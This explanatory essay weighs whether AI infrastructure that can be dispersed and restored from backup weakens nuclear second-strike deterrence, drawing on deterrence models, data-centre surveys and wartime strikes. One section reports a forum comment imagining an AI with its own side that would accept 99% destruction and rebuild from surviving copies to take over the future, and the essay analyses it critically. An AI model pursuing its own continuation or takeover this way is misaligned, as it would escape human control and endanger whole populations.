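# Whether AI systems that can be dispersed and restored from backup weaken the deterrent value of a nuclear second strike

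## How a second strike deters, and the argument that AI resilience weakens it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Since the late 1950s, deterrence has rested mainly on the second strike, nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. A first strike is the opening nuclear attack, usually meant to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. If each side could still devastate the other after a first strike, neither has good reason to strike first. This standoff is usually called mutual assured destruction.

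Artificial intelligence could weaken the deterrent value of a second strike in two ways. Most writing on the subject is about whether AI could help an attacker destroy, block or paralyse the weapons that would be used to retaliate. A much less common argument is that AI could make the attacker itself less vulnerable to retaliation. A country whose economy and armed forces ran on AI could spread its data centres over many sites, keep backups of its AI systems, absorb the retaliation and rebuild from whatever was left. Such a country might have less reason to fear a second strike, even if all the weapons got through.

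### Punishment, denial and hidden weapons

Deterrence by denial makes an attack look unlikely to achieve its aim, as a missile shield or a dug-in army does. Deterrence by punishment threatens ruinous retaliation even if the attack succeeds. A second strike deters by punishment, since it cannot save the cities the attacker has already hit. Its whole value therefore lies in the attacker believing beforehand that it would come.

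That belief depends more on how many of a state's warheads would still work after an attack than on how many it owns. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, was interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast alongside Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. She explained that a substantial part of the force must survive any attack an adversary could mount, endure through the conflict that follows, and be able to inflict "unacceptable damage". Assured retaliation is the near-certainty that enough weapons and command capability will survive to do this. According to an Atlantic Council analysis of NATO's nuclear posture, secure second-strike forces also strengthen strategic stability, the situation in which nuclear-armed states lack the incentive to strike first.

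An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to aim at weapons and command rather than cities and the economy. Strategists call this counterforce. Missile silos and bombers are easy to find, because silos do not move and bombers stand on known airfields. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale examines a surprise attack in peacetime and finds that nearly all the other targets are at known locations too, because most submarines are in port and Russia and China keep their truck-mounted missiles in garrison. The exceptions are a handful of submarines at sea. Once a state raises its alert level, the targets become much harder to find, because the trucks drive out and hide under bridges, in tunnels and beneath netting, and more submarines leave port.

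Submarines matter most for a second strike because they are hard to find. They are built to be quiet, and they patrol somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, in water that blocks radar almost completely. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single one that escapes is probably enough to deny the attacker a meaningful victory. Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear deterrent. Their commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country, so killing the government in London would not reliably prevent retaliation.

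Silo missiles are protected differently. A land-based missile takes a little under thirty minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a state with good radars and satellites may fire its own silo missiles before the incoming warheads land. Under this policy, called launch on warning, an attacker has to destroy the silos quickly as well as thoroughly.

### The chance of the blow and the harm it does

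A retaliatory threat has two parts: the chance that the blow lands, and the harm it does if it lands. Write *p* for the chance, *H* for the harm as the attacker's own leaders would count it, and *G* for what they expect to gain from a first strike. In the simplest model, punishment deters when

*p* × *H* > *G*, or equivalently when *p* > *G* / *H*.

Suppose the attacker's leaders put the gain from a first strike at 10 and the loss from retaliation at 1,000 (the units are arbitrary). A chance of retaliation just above 1% is then enough to deter them. This is why a few submarines can restrain a far stronger state, and why an attacker must be almost certain that a disarming strike will work before it looks attractive. If the loss falls to 50, the chance of retaliation has to exceed 20% to deter. If it falls below 10, even certain retaliation no longer deters. At that point the victim would have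 to find a way to hurt the attacker more, because hiding its submarines better only makes retaliation more likely.

Real leaders do not multiply probabilities by losses so neatly, and some would refuse to risk the destruction of their capital at almost any odds. The scale of retaliation also varies. Five warheads might get through, or three hundred, so *H* is better pictured as a curve that rises with the number of warheads that arrive. An AI system that located submarines would move the attacker down the curve, towards fewer arriving warheads. Resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack or to recover after it, would lower the curve itself, so that the same number of warheads did less lasting harm.

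Strategists already disagree about the curve's shape, for reasons unrelated to AI. In the view Winter-Levy associates with the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, the curve rises almost at once to a level of damage no government could accept. An attacker who destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would still face devastation from the remaining 10%, and so would gain very little. The rival view, damage limitation, has long been US government policy but has more limited support among academics. Its adherents see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think that difference justifies holding an adversary's weapons at risk. Winter-Levy considers it a political question what damage counts as unacceptable, and says the answer will depend on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology.

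Pimpale also lists the attacker's willingness to accept retaliation among the factors that limit a counterforce attack, separately from the factors involved in finding and hitting weapons. He thinks much depends on whether the attacker would tolerate the loss of "a city or two". But he treats that willingness as a fact about the regime and its circumstances. On the resilience argument, it would also depend on engineering, because a state could raise its tolerance by building AI systems that can be dispersed and restored from backup.

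### Could AI stop the retaliation?

The worry that technology might expose hidden weapons predates the current AI boom. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) describes a future in which new sensors and large-scale data analysis reveal submarines and mobile missiles, so that states can no longer count on being able to retaliate after a first strike. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that a technology that removed a rival's second strike would give its owner a clear reason to start a war, and the rival a reason to act before the technology arrived. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* discusses other dangers, including machine miscalculation and the speed of AI-enabled warfare, but concludes that the relationship between AI and stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities.

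Lalwani identifies three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could find and destroy the whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), cut the command and communication networks used to order retaliation, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliatory strike. Each lowers the chance that any warheads reach their targets, or the number that do. Writers disagree about how much AI could help with any of them.

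Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect retaliation to remain possible in most futures. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine, truck and silo at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender can respond cheaply with decoys, road netting and underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. Winter-Levy writes that the United States could spend about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Both authors warn, however, that if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, a rival might not adapt in time, and there would be dangerous windows of vulnerability. A sudden improvement in analysing intelligence that the United States already gathers would be the hardest to guard against because, unlike new satellites and interceptors, it would be invisible to a rival.

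Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, leave open whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could defeat a nuclear deterrent. They point out that nuclear weapons are crude and hard to hack, since a warhead needs no computer and missiles can fly on technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise. Physics also limits how far a submarine's noise carries through churning water. But an AI might break into the systems that transmit launch orders. Goldstein and Salib are more confident that a state expecting to lose its deterrent would adopt riskier postures, such as giving more people launch authority or using automatic launch systems. This would raise the danger of an accidental war even if the state's fears were wrong. If deterrence does hold, they think the winner of the AGI race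 could prevail in proxy wars but could not dictate terms to a nuclear rival on the rival's own soil.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is the most worried of these writers, and his argument is about cost. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence always loses the spending race. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, a tenth of the missile's price. In his longer piece, the United States has 44 interceptors with 55% accuracy each, enough to stop about 24 warheads if every interceptor targeted a different one. Yet he thinks a country with a big enough AI lead could afford around 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and could break out in two to five years. This assumes the rival's costs don't fall. Pimpale puts the current American lead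 over China at seven months, and a rival that close behind would soon have much the same savings, so his scenario depends on a far wider gap than the one he observes.

These authors disagree considerably about whether retaliation would reach its targets, but they all assume that a large retaliatory strike that did would be a catastrophe for the country that attacked first.

### The argument from resilience

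A reader's reply to a forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, challenges that assumption. The post itself, like other work on stopping retaliation, considers disarming strikes and missile defences. It adds a third route, "escalation management", which means extracting concessions one at a time, each too small to justify nuclear war, perhaps with the help of highly persuasive AI. The post argues that nuclear weapons mostly delay defeat by a country with superior AI, but it doubts that an American lead would be enough against China, which has its own AI industry and could keep reinforcing its deterrent. It suggests that Russia, with almost no ability to compete in AI, might decline economically until it collapsed, and that the smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome.

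The commenter added that AI infrastructure can be spread out, and that AI systems lost in a war can be restored afterwards from backups or surviving copies, which would make a country much less sensitive to the damage from a second strike. Unlike humans, the commenter wrote, an AI "could be fine with 99% destruction of their own side", provided the enemy was wholly destroyed. The surviving 1% could then rebuild and "take over the lightcone without opposition". In physics, the lightcone is everything that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach, and on this forum it means the whole future that a civilisation could claim.

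The reply starts with a country that uses AI, then shifts to an AI that has its own side and judges for itself what losses are tolerable. A human government with a well-dispersed AI industry still has a population to lose, and its leaders have families and homes in the cities under threat. An AI system that had taken control of a state, or that steered its decisions, might weigh its losses differently. The post's author accepted that agents differ in this respect, and answered that much depends on how easily an opponent can threaten what a given government or AI values.

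Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Enough survives. After the retaliation, some of the attacker's AI systems or stored copies of them remain, together with enough compute (chips, and the power and cooling they need) to run them.
2. The survivors can restore the lost systems from backup. In practice this means copying an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the software around them onto working machines.
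3. The remnant can rebuild industry and military power, and not only its own data centres.
4. Whoever decides on war cares mainly about things that the remnant can rebuild.
5. The enemy cannot recover, or cannot recover soon enough to matter.

If all five premises hold, retaliation only delays the decision-maker and destroys some replaceable equipment, so the threat of it deters less. The following sections test each premise in turn.

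The premises about survival, restoration and rebuilding are claims about engineering and economics, and together they concern how much of the physical damage is temporary. They do not establish that *H* is small, because a country could regain every factory and still have lost most of its people. To conclude that recoverable damage is tolerable, the argument also needs the premise about what the decision-maker values. For a human government, this looks like the hardest premise to grant. For an AI acting on its own account, the engineering premises may be harder to grant, since it would need machines to do all the physical work that people do now.

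The premise about the enemy concerns the gain, *G*. Ending up with 1% of one's former strength is a good outcome only if nobody else has more. If two countries start out equal and the attacker keeps 1% of its strength while the victim keeps 5%, the war leaves the attacker with a fifth of its enemy's strength, and the enemy has every reason to destroy what remains. The commenter imagines only two sides, but a large neutral state untouched by the war would also be far stronger than an attacker reduced to 1%, whatever had happened to the original enemy.

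Complete destruction also takes more warheads than a counterforce strike. An attacker who only wants to avoid retaliation can aim its warheads at silos, ports and command posts. One who also wants to prevent any recovery needs enough for cities, factories and power stations, out of the same stock. The post puts China's total at around 600 warheads, and its author already doubts that this is enough to cover the areas of ocean where submarines might be. If the attacker loses 99% of everything, a large part of the victim's arsenal must have survived or launched in time, so the attacker's strike on those weapons has largely failed. The 99% case therefore assumes that the attacker failed in this way but still achieved its largest aim of preventing recovery. This is possible, since a country can fire its missiles and still lose its cities.

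Resilience would also weaken some proposed remedies for a failing deterrent. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause nuclear winter, a climate collapse that no missile shield could prevent. The forum post mentions engineered bioweapons and "salted" bombs, which spread long-lasting fallout. All of these would mainly harm living things, so a decision-maker that needed neither harvests nor healthy people would be less deterred by them, though a badly disturbed climate could still disrupt power supplies and industry.

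Resilience can weaken deterrence without the extreme figures in the reply. In the simple model, an attacker can accept twice the chance of retaliation if resilience halves the harm. If dispersed industry halved the harm and the sensors and interceptors that Pimpale describes halved the chance of retaliation, the attacker's expected loss would fall to a quarter of its original level, even if neither improvement alone came close to making a first strike safe. A government might reach that position without deciding that it could live with 99% destruction.

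## Whether dispersed AI infrastructure would survive a nuclear attack

A data centre is a much easier target than a submarine because it cannot move and is hard to hide. The largest use as much electricity as a city and release nearly all of it as heat through outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of the largest sites, estimates their size from satellite photographs and building permits, and any nuclear-armed state could do the same. Whether a country's AI would survive therefore depends mostly on how many separate sites hold its compute and whether one strike or failure could disable several of them.

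### Where the compute is

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the output of one Nvidia H100 chip. In late November 2026 the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1,475,000. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had just over a million, and three more American sites had roughly 800,000 each. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it projects that a single Meta site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

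No single site holds much of the world's AI compute. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, put the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, when the largest site had about 3% of it. The top few dozen sites together matter more than the largest one. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September. The rest is outside the database, probably including some large sites that Epoch AI has yet to add. By November the database covered 99 sites, 37 of them in five American states, including 15 in Texas.

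China has far less compute than the United States. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, found that only three of the sixty-odd largest sites running or under construction in July were Chinese. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of the biggest, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible from space to estimate how much heat the units could remove and hence how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity at the time. Colossus 2 has since grown, so the figure is now nearer 5.5%.

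Some Chinese sites may be bigger than Horinger. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site and switched on part of it. That does not fit easily with Cottier and Bye's view that only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the main constraint is chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

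China's smaller total does not make its compute better dispersed. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger alone had taken 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold. A single strike on the site, where the 910C is the main chip, would remove a larger share of that stock than losing the world's largest site would have removed from the global total in March.

### Warheads against sites

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 retaliatory warheads arrive, about as many as one submarine can carry, and that each independently has an 80% chance of destroying its target.

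If the country keeps its compute in 20 large sites, the retaliator can send ten warheads to each. The chance that a given site survives all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, and the chance that any of the 20 survives is about one in half a million. Even three warheads per site, 60 in all, would have an 85% chance of destroying all 20.

If the same compute were spread evenly over 2,000 small sites, the retaliator would do best to send each warhead to a different site, and would destroy 160 of them on average, or 8%. Better missiles would hardly help, since 200 perfect warheads could destroy only 10%. To destroy half the sites, the retaliator would need about 1,250 warheads, which is roughly twice China's whole stockpile and a large part of what either the United States or Russia has deployed.

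The actual distribution lies between these cases. With 198 warheads, a retaliator could send two to each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database and expect to destroy about 95. On the September figure, that would remove about half of the world's AI compute. But the rest would be spread over many countries, and the attacker might own or control only part of it.

The example also assumes that one warhead destroys one site. A 100-kiloton warhead exploding in the air wrecks most ordinary buildings within about three kilometres, and data centre companies tend to build next to each other, where there are already power lines and fibre. If the 2,000 small sites stood in 200 clusters of ten, each small enough for one warhead to destroy, the same 200 warheads would destroy 80% of the compute instead of 8%. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one site, so some of the large campuses it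 lists would need several warheads, but a retaliator that can spare ten for each has enough.

### Why training gathers in one place and running a model need not

Companies could have built thousands of small sites, but they build giant ones largely because of how training works. Each chip, or group of chips, processes its own portion of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. All of them must then combine their results before the next step, so that every copy of the model stays the same.

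A full exchange of data for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, is two terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second between two cities would take 160 seconds to carry it. If the calculation took ten seconds, the chips would be idle 94% of the time. Inside one campus, thousands of short links carry the data in parallel, which removes most of the wait.

A company with enough money can lay more fibre between data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra synchronously across several data centres in 2023. Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to work together on single training runs over a dedicated network. Both arrangements connect a few very large sites, so they do little to help the infrastructure survive an attack.

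Researchers have also found ways for the sites to exchange less data. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps before the sites average their changes. This would cut idle time in the example above from 94% to about 3%. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the method has to keep this from spoiling the result. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model with a version of DiLoCo, using machines on three continents. This showed that ordinary internet links can be enough, though the model was very small by leading companies' standards.

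*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the infrastructure vendor Introl, makes the boldest claim. It describes a Chinese network that went live in December 2025, connects 40 cities, and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That number means little without knowing what the network was computing, because a job that rarely needs to exchange data between sites will run efficiently on almost any network. And if training depends on fibre between the cities, an attacker can cut the fibre as well as hit the cities.

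Running a finished model is much easier to disperse than training one. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one or two modern AI servers. Each server can answer requests independently, so losing 8% of the servers cuts output by about 8%. If one copy needed the equivalent of 16 H100s, 1% of Colossus 2 could still run about 900 copies, provided a stored copy of the model also survived. That could be enough to keep a country's wartime planning, coding and analysis going, but the remaining hardware could not train a successor at anything near the old pace.

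Many data centres exist, but most could not house AI servers without more power and cooling. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds in China and more than 5,000 elsewhere. Cottier and Bye note that modern AI servers are often over ten times as power-dense as the industry average. At Horinger, they excluded a whole zone of nearly identical buildings from their estimate because the roofs had too few cooling towers. A government that wanted 2,000 useful sites would have to fit them out and install the chips before the war.

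### How separate sites fail together

All this arithmetic depends on the sites failing independently, and the power grid is the most obvious reason to doubt that they would. A US federal study, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2014, found that losing nine critical substations on a hot day could black out the whole country. In July 2024, a fault on one high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to drop off the grid almost at once, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand. Their backup systems took over, and the episode did no lasting harm. After a nuclear attack, though, the grid might stay down for much longer than the fuel for backup generators would last.

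Data centres commonly store enough diesel to run their backup generators for a day or two, after which they need deliveries that fallout could prevent. Emergency planners use a rule of thumb that the radiation from fallout drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time, so after 49 hours it is about 1% of what it was after one hour. In a heavily contaminated area that started at 10 sieverts per hour, the rate would still be 0.1 sieverts per hour after two days. In one hour there, a delivery driver would receive twice the annual limit for an American radiation worker. Deliveries could continue in areas without heavy fallout if there were still drivers, passable roads and a working refinery. Some new data centres burn natural gas on site instead, but they depend on a pipeline.

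Cooling equipment is also exposed. The towers and chillers in Cottier and Bye's photographs stand on roofs, where a blast too weak to bring down the building could still wreck them. Even undamaged servers might then have to shut down within minutes because of the heat. Operators would compete for the same technicians, pumps and transformers, and a new large transformer could take two years or more to arrive even in the peacetime market of the mid-2020s. Replacing burnt-out chips would depend on whether any factory could still make them.

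An attacker can also damage many sites without aiming at any of them. A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the atmosphere causes no blast on the ground, but it sends an electromagnetic pulse to everything within its line of sight. From a height of 400 km, the horizon is about 2,200 km away, so a single burst over Kansas would reach most of the mainland United States. The pulse's initial spike lasts less than a millionth of a second but can burn out electronics, especially at the ends of long cables. A slower disturbance follows for minutes and drives currents through transmission lines. These currents can overheat transformers or make the grid collapse.

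Most direct measurements of the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion come from tests in 1962. Starfish Prime, an American 1.4-megaton explosion 400 km above the Pacific, knocked out about 300 street lights and damaged a telephone company's microwave link in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away, but Hawaii as a whole kept its electricity. A smaller Soviet test over Kazakhstan that October disabled about 570 km of overhead telephone line and started a fire at a power station. Modern electronics are more delicate than the equipment of 1962, and an explosion more directly overhead could produce a much stronger field.

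Official and industry estimates differ widely on how badly an electromagnetic pulse would damage a modern grid. A commission that Congress created to study the threat warned in 2008 that a pulse could cause outages lasting months or years. In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, modeled a pulse that blacked out several states and damaged or disrupted the digital relays at about 5% of transmission line ends, but ruined very few transformers. This looks more like a long regional power cut than the destruction of the grid, though the institute did not consider a grid that had also lost substations to direct hits. Neither estimate covers how many AI servers would burn out.

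More compute would therefore survive an attack than would keep running. In the 2,000-site example, 92% of the sites escape the warheads. If only one in five of those had power and cooling a week later, the country would be running on about 18% of its former compute. The intact chips at the other sites would be valuable again once power returned, but until then the country would have to fight with the 18%.

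### Attacks on data centres in wartime

The war in Ukraine gives some evidence. Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion. Ukraine had just begun moving government data to commercial data centres elsewhere in Europe, and its administration kept working. The dispersal worked because Russia was unwilling to bomb the countries that held the data.

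The 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf were a harder test. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain with a near miss. Tom's Hardware, citing the data centre standards body Uptime Institute, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, so the data centres were the intended targets.

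AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with their own power and cooling, far enough apart that an ordinary accident should disable only one zone. In the Emirates, the drones took two of the three zones offline. At one struck site, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*, firefighters cut off both the mains supply and the backup generators while they fought the blaze. AWS also reported structural damage, and water damage from the firefighting (Fortune, 2026). In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, which put the whole region offline.

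Service had still not returned six months later. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what the system's redundancy was designed to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). AWS continued work on the other two Emirati zones and promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

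A few drones caused this damage. An Iranian attack drone typically carries a few tens of kilograms of explosive, while a 100-kiloton warhead releases as much energy as about two million 50-kilogram charges. Still, six months is a poor measure of how fast a determined state could repair a site. A company has little reason to rebuild under continuing attack, so the delay might reflect commercial caution as much as physical damage. However, AWS had intact suppliers, plenty of money and a functioning home country, and a state recovering from nuclear retaliation would be short of all of these.

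AWS said that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach, Haranas reports. The company had told them to use regions outside the Middle East, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media. This supports the resilience argument, but the regions that took over were thousands of kilometres from the fighting and had power and spare capacity. If the United States or China were attacked, many of the country's other large sites would be targets in the same strike.

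Putting AI in friendly countries might help, as hosting abroad helped Ukraine. Epoch AI already lists sites in Malaysia. But the Emirates and Bahrain came under attack partly because they hosted American bases. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that a gap in AI capability could itself provoke strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. A foreign data centre that kept a nuclear attacker's army running would be an obvious target for retaliation, and the host country would know this when deciding whether to leave it on.

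### Underground and in orbit

After the strikes, the Emirates began considering underground data centres, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The Swedish provider Bahnhof already runs one in a former civil-defence bunker beneath about 30 metres of Stockholm granite, and Iron Mountain runs another in an old limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Rock protects well against blast, fallout and the fast part of an electromagnetic pulse, so a buried site could well survive a near miss that would flatten an ordinary warehouse.

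However, these sites mostly store records and run conventional servers, which produce much less heat than a large AI cluster. Colossus 2's chips and other computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat that has to be removed. A mine that housed the same machines would still need cooling towers or a large supply of cold water, along with power lines and fibre from outside. A retaliator could destroy those and leave the chips intact but useless until somebody repaired the damage. A small reserve of a few hundred servers, with its own generators and months of fuel, would be far easier to power and cool, so burying one seems a much more plausible way to keep some AI running than burying an entire industry.

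Computers in orbit would be out of reach of blast and fallout, but those launched so far give little reason to rely on them. In May 2025, China launched twelve computing satellites with a stated combined speed of five quadrillion operations per second, comparable to two or three H100s if the figure refers to low-precision arithmetic. That November, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100. A thousand such satellites would have less than a tenth of one percent of Colossus 2's compute, and the country would still need ground stations to use them.

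Satellites are also vulnerable to nuclear weapons. The 1962 Starfish Prime nuclear test left a belt of trapped radiation around the Earth that disabled several satellites over the following months, roughly a third of those then in low orbit. Operators can add shielding, but it increases the weight of every launch. A single high-altitude explosion could ruin much of an unshielded fleet and also send an electromagnetic pulse through the power grid below.

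## What can be restored from a backup, and what cannot

Storing an AI system is much easier than running one. Stored copies need no cooling, almost no power and very little space, so a state could hide hundreds of them in places a retaliator would not think to target. Some copies would very probably survive a nuclear attack. Restoring one to working order would depend on what else the state had stored with it and what hardware was left.

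### What a backup contains

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, gives an idea of how much storage a model's weights need. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's public description, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format, or about 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026), a guide from the cloud vendor Yotta Labs. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link could send it to another city in about 21 minutes.

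The weights do nothing without software that loads them onto chips and runs them, and engineers write that software for particular kinds of chip. The survivors would also need the configuration, meaning the settings and instructions that fit the model to its job. For example, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on conversations that kept the model's earlier reasoning, so the surrounding software has to send that reasoning back, unedited, with every new message. A team that didn't know this might restore a system that ran but worked badly. The survivors would also need the databases, documents and program code the system was using when the attack came, and the tasks it was still working on. Finally, they would need the passwords and cryptographic keys that unlock the backup and let the system into the networks and machines it operates.

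These parts go out of date at different rates. A finished model's weights do not change, so an old copy works as well as a new one. Other data must be backed up more often; a railway's stock records, for example, are nearly worthless after a year. An AI system restored from an old backup would also have no information about the war, so someone would have to give it current facts, such as which bridges were still standing. A state that wanted to continue training the model would also need to store the training data and the values that common training methods keep, which take up about 12 bytes for each weight, or 34 terabytes for a model of this size.

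Running the model again takes far more equipment than storing it. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could barely hold Kimi K3's weights, with no memory left to run the model. Yotta Labs reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for serving many users. The chips also need fast connections. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", sections of the network that specialise during training, and each piece of text passes through only 16 of them in a layer. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips constantly exchange data. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated the model on 192 combinations of servers, networks and settings, and found that communication took 89% of the running time on average. The slowest combination took almost sixteen times as long as the fastest. Salvaged chips joined by ordinary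 cables might therefore run the model, but slowly.

### Error correction and distance

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that digital information can last almost indefinitely. It asks whether an institution staffed by artificial general intelligence could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and begins with the small faults that accumulate in any storage device.

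The simplest way to protect a file is to store several copies. Suppose faults flip 1% of the bits in each copy, at random. With three copies and a majority vote on every bit, the error rate falls to about 0.03%, because at least two copies must be wrong at the same bit. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%. Modern error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less extra storage. A similar method protects calculations, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

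All of this depends on faults being independent. If a meteor hits a computer, it destroys every bit at once, and no error-correcting code can recover the data. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution also keep copies of its information in many places around the world and replace any that are lost, so that only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. They apply the same approach to everything an institution needs to recover. Because AI systems are software and can be copied, they argue, an institution with enough resources could spread them across the Earth, along with the equipment and supplies for rebuilding.

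They test the idea mainly against natural disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity chiefly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for several years and kills crops. In their view, an AI civilisation could survive this on nuclear power or stored energy. The same would presumably apply to a nuclear winter.

Finnveden and colleagues largely assume away the problem of an armed rival. Their institution already has "uncontested military and economic dominance" and uses it to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction. A state facing a nuclear second strike has an enemy that can attack many places within an hour and can choose targets for the damage their loss would do. The argument that information can be restored still holds up fairly well in that case, because small drives are easy to hide. The argument that resources can be restored does not carry over so easily,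 since power stations and chip factories are large and their locations are known. Finnveden and colleagues also assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, so the institution never runs short of workers.

### Copies that fail together

If each of *n* copies survives independently with probability *s*, the chance of losing them all is (1 − *s*)^*n*. If each copy has only a 10% chance of surviving, a state with 10 copies has a 35% chance of losing them all. It needs 44 copies to bring that below 1%, and with 100 copies the chance is about 0.003%. A state could easily afford 100 copies of a 1.56-terabyte file.

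Now add a single cause that ruins every copy together, with probability *c*. The chance of total loss becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)^*n*.

If there is a 5% chance that a single failure destroys every copy, however many there are, then 100 copies leave the chance of total loss just above 5%, and a million would barely lower it. Once a state has a few dozen copies, its money is better spent on reducing the risk of such a failure than on making more copies.

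Some failures could affect every backup at once. If an intruder altered the weights before anyone copied them, every backup would contain the sabotage. Engineers can detect later changes by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but a fingerprint taken after the sabotage would match the altered files and so would not reveal it. Systems that synchronise automatically are also risky, because they can copy deletions as well as new data.

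Encryption keys may be the most awkward case. The best models are valuable secrets, and every extra copy gives spies another chance to steal one, so a careful state would encrypt its backups. It might then split the key among five officials, any three of whom could unlock the files. If each official had an independent 50% chance of surviving and being reachable, the state would lose the key half the time, however many copies of the weights remained. More key-holders in safer places would improve the odds but make the key harder to keep secret.

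Using different kinds of backup can reduce the chance of losing everything further than adding more copies of one kind can. Two sets with separate keys, software and staff, each with an independent 5% chance of complete failure, would both fail only 0.25% of the time. Open models avoid the problem of keys. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without one, so nobody could now expect to destroy every copy, but the enemy can have it too.

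### What Estonia and Ukraine preserved

Estonia has planned longer than most countries for the loss of its own territory. It began by having diplomats carry hard drives of important state data to embassies abroad, according to *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026). Estonia's National Audit Office reviewed the backups in 2018 and found that couriers took copies of only five of the ten critical databases abroad, once every three months, and that nobody had tested whether a working system could be recovered from them (ERR News, *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*). The officials responsible for the databases doubted that they could get the copies running quickly, because they would also need working application software and support services. For the other five databases, Estonia had no assurance that the data would survive the loss of its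 local data centres.

By then Estonia was preparing a better arrangement, a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. This is a set of servers in a foreign data centre with legal immunity like that of an embassy building. The immunity protects the servers from the host country's police and courts, but not from missiles. Estonia moved its first four databases there, including the land and business registries, in June 2019 and planned to move six more by September (Euronews, 2019).

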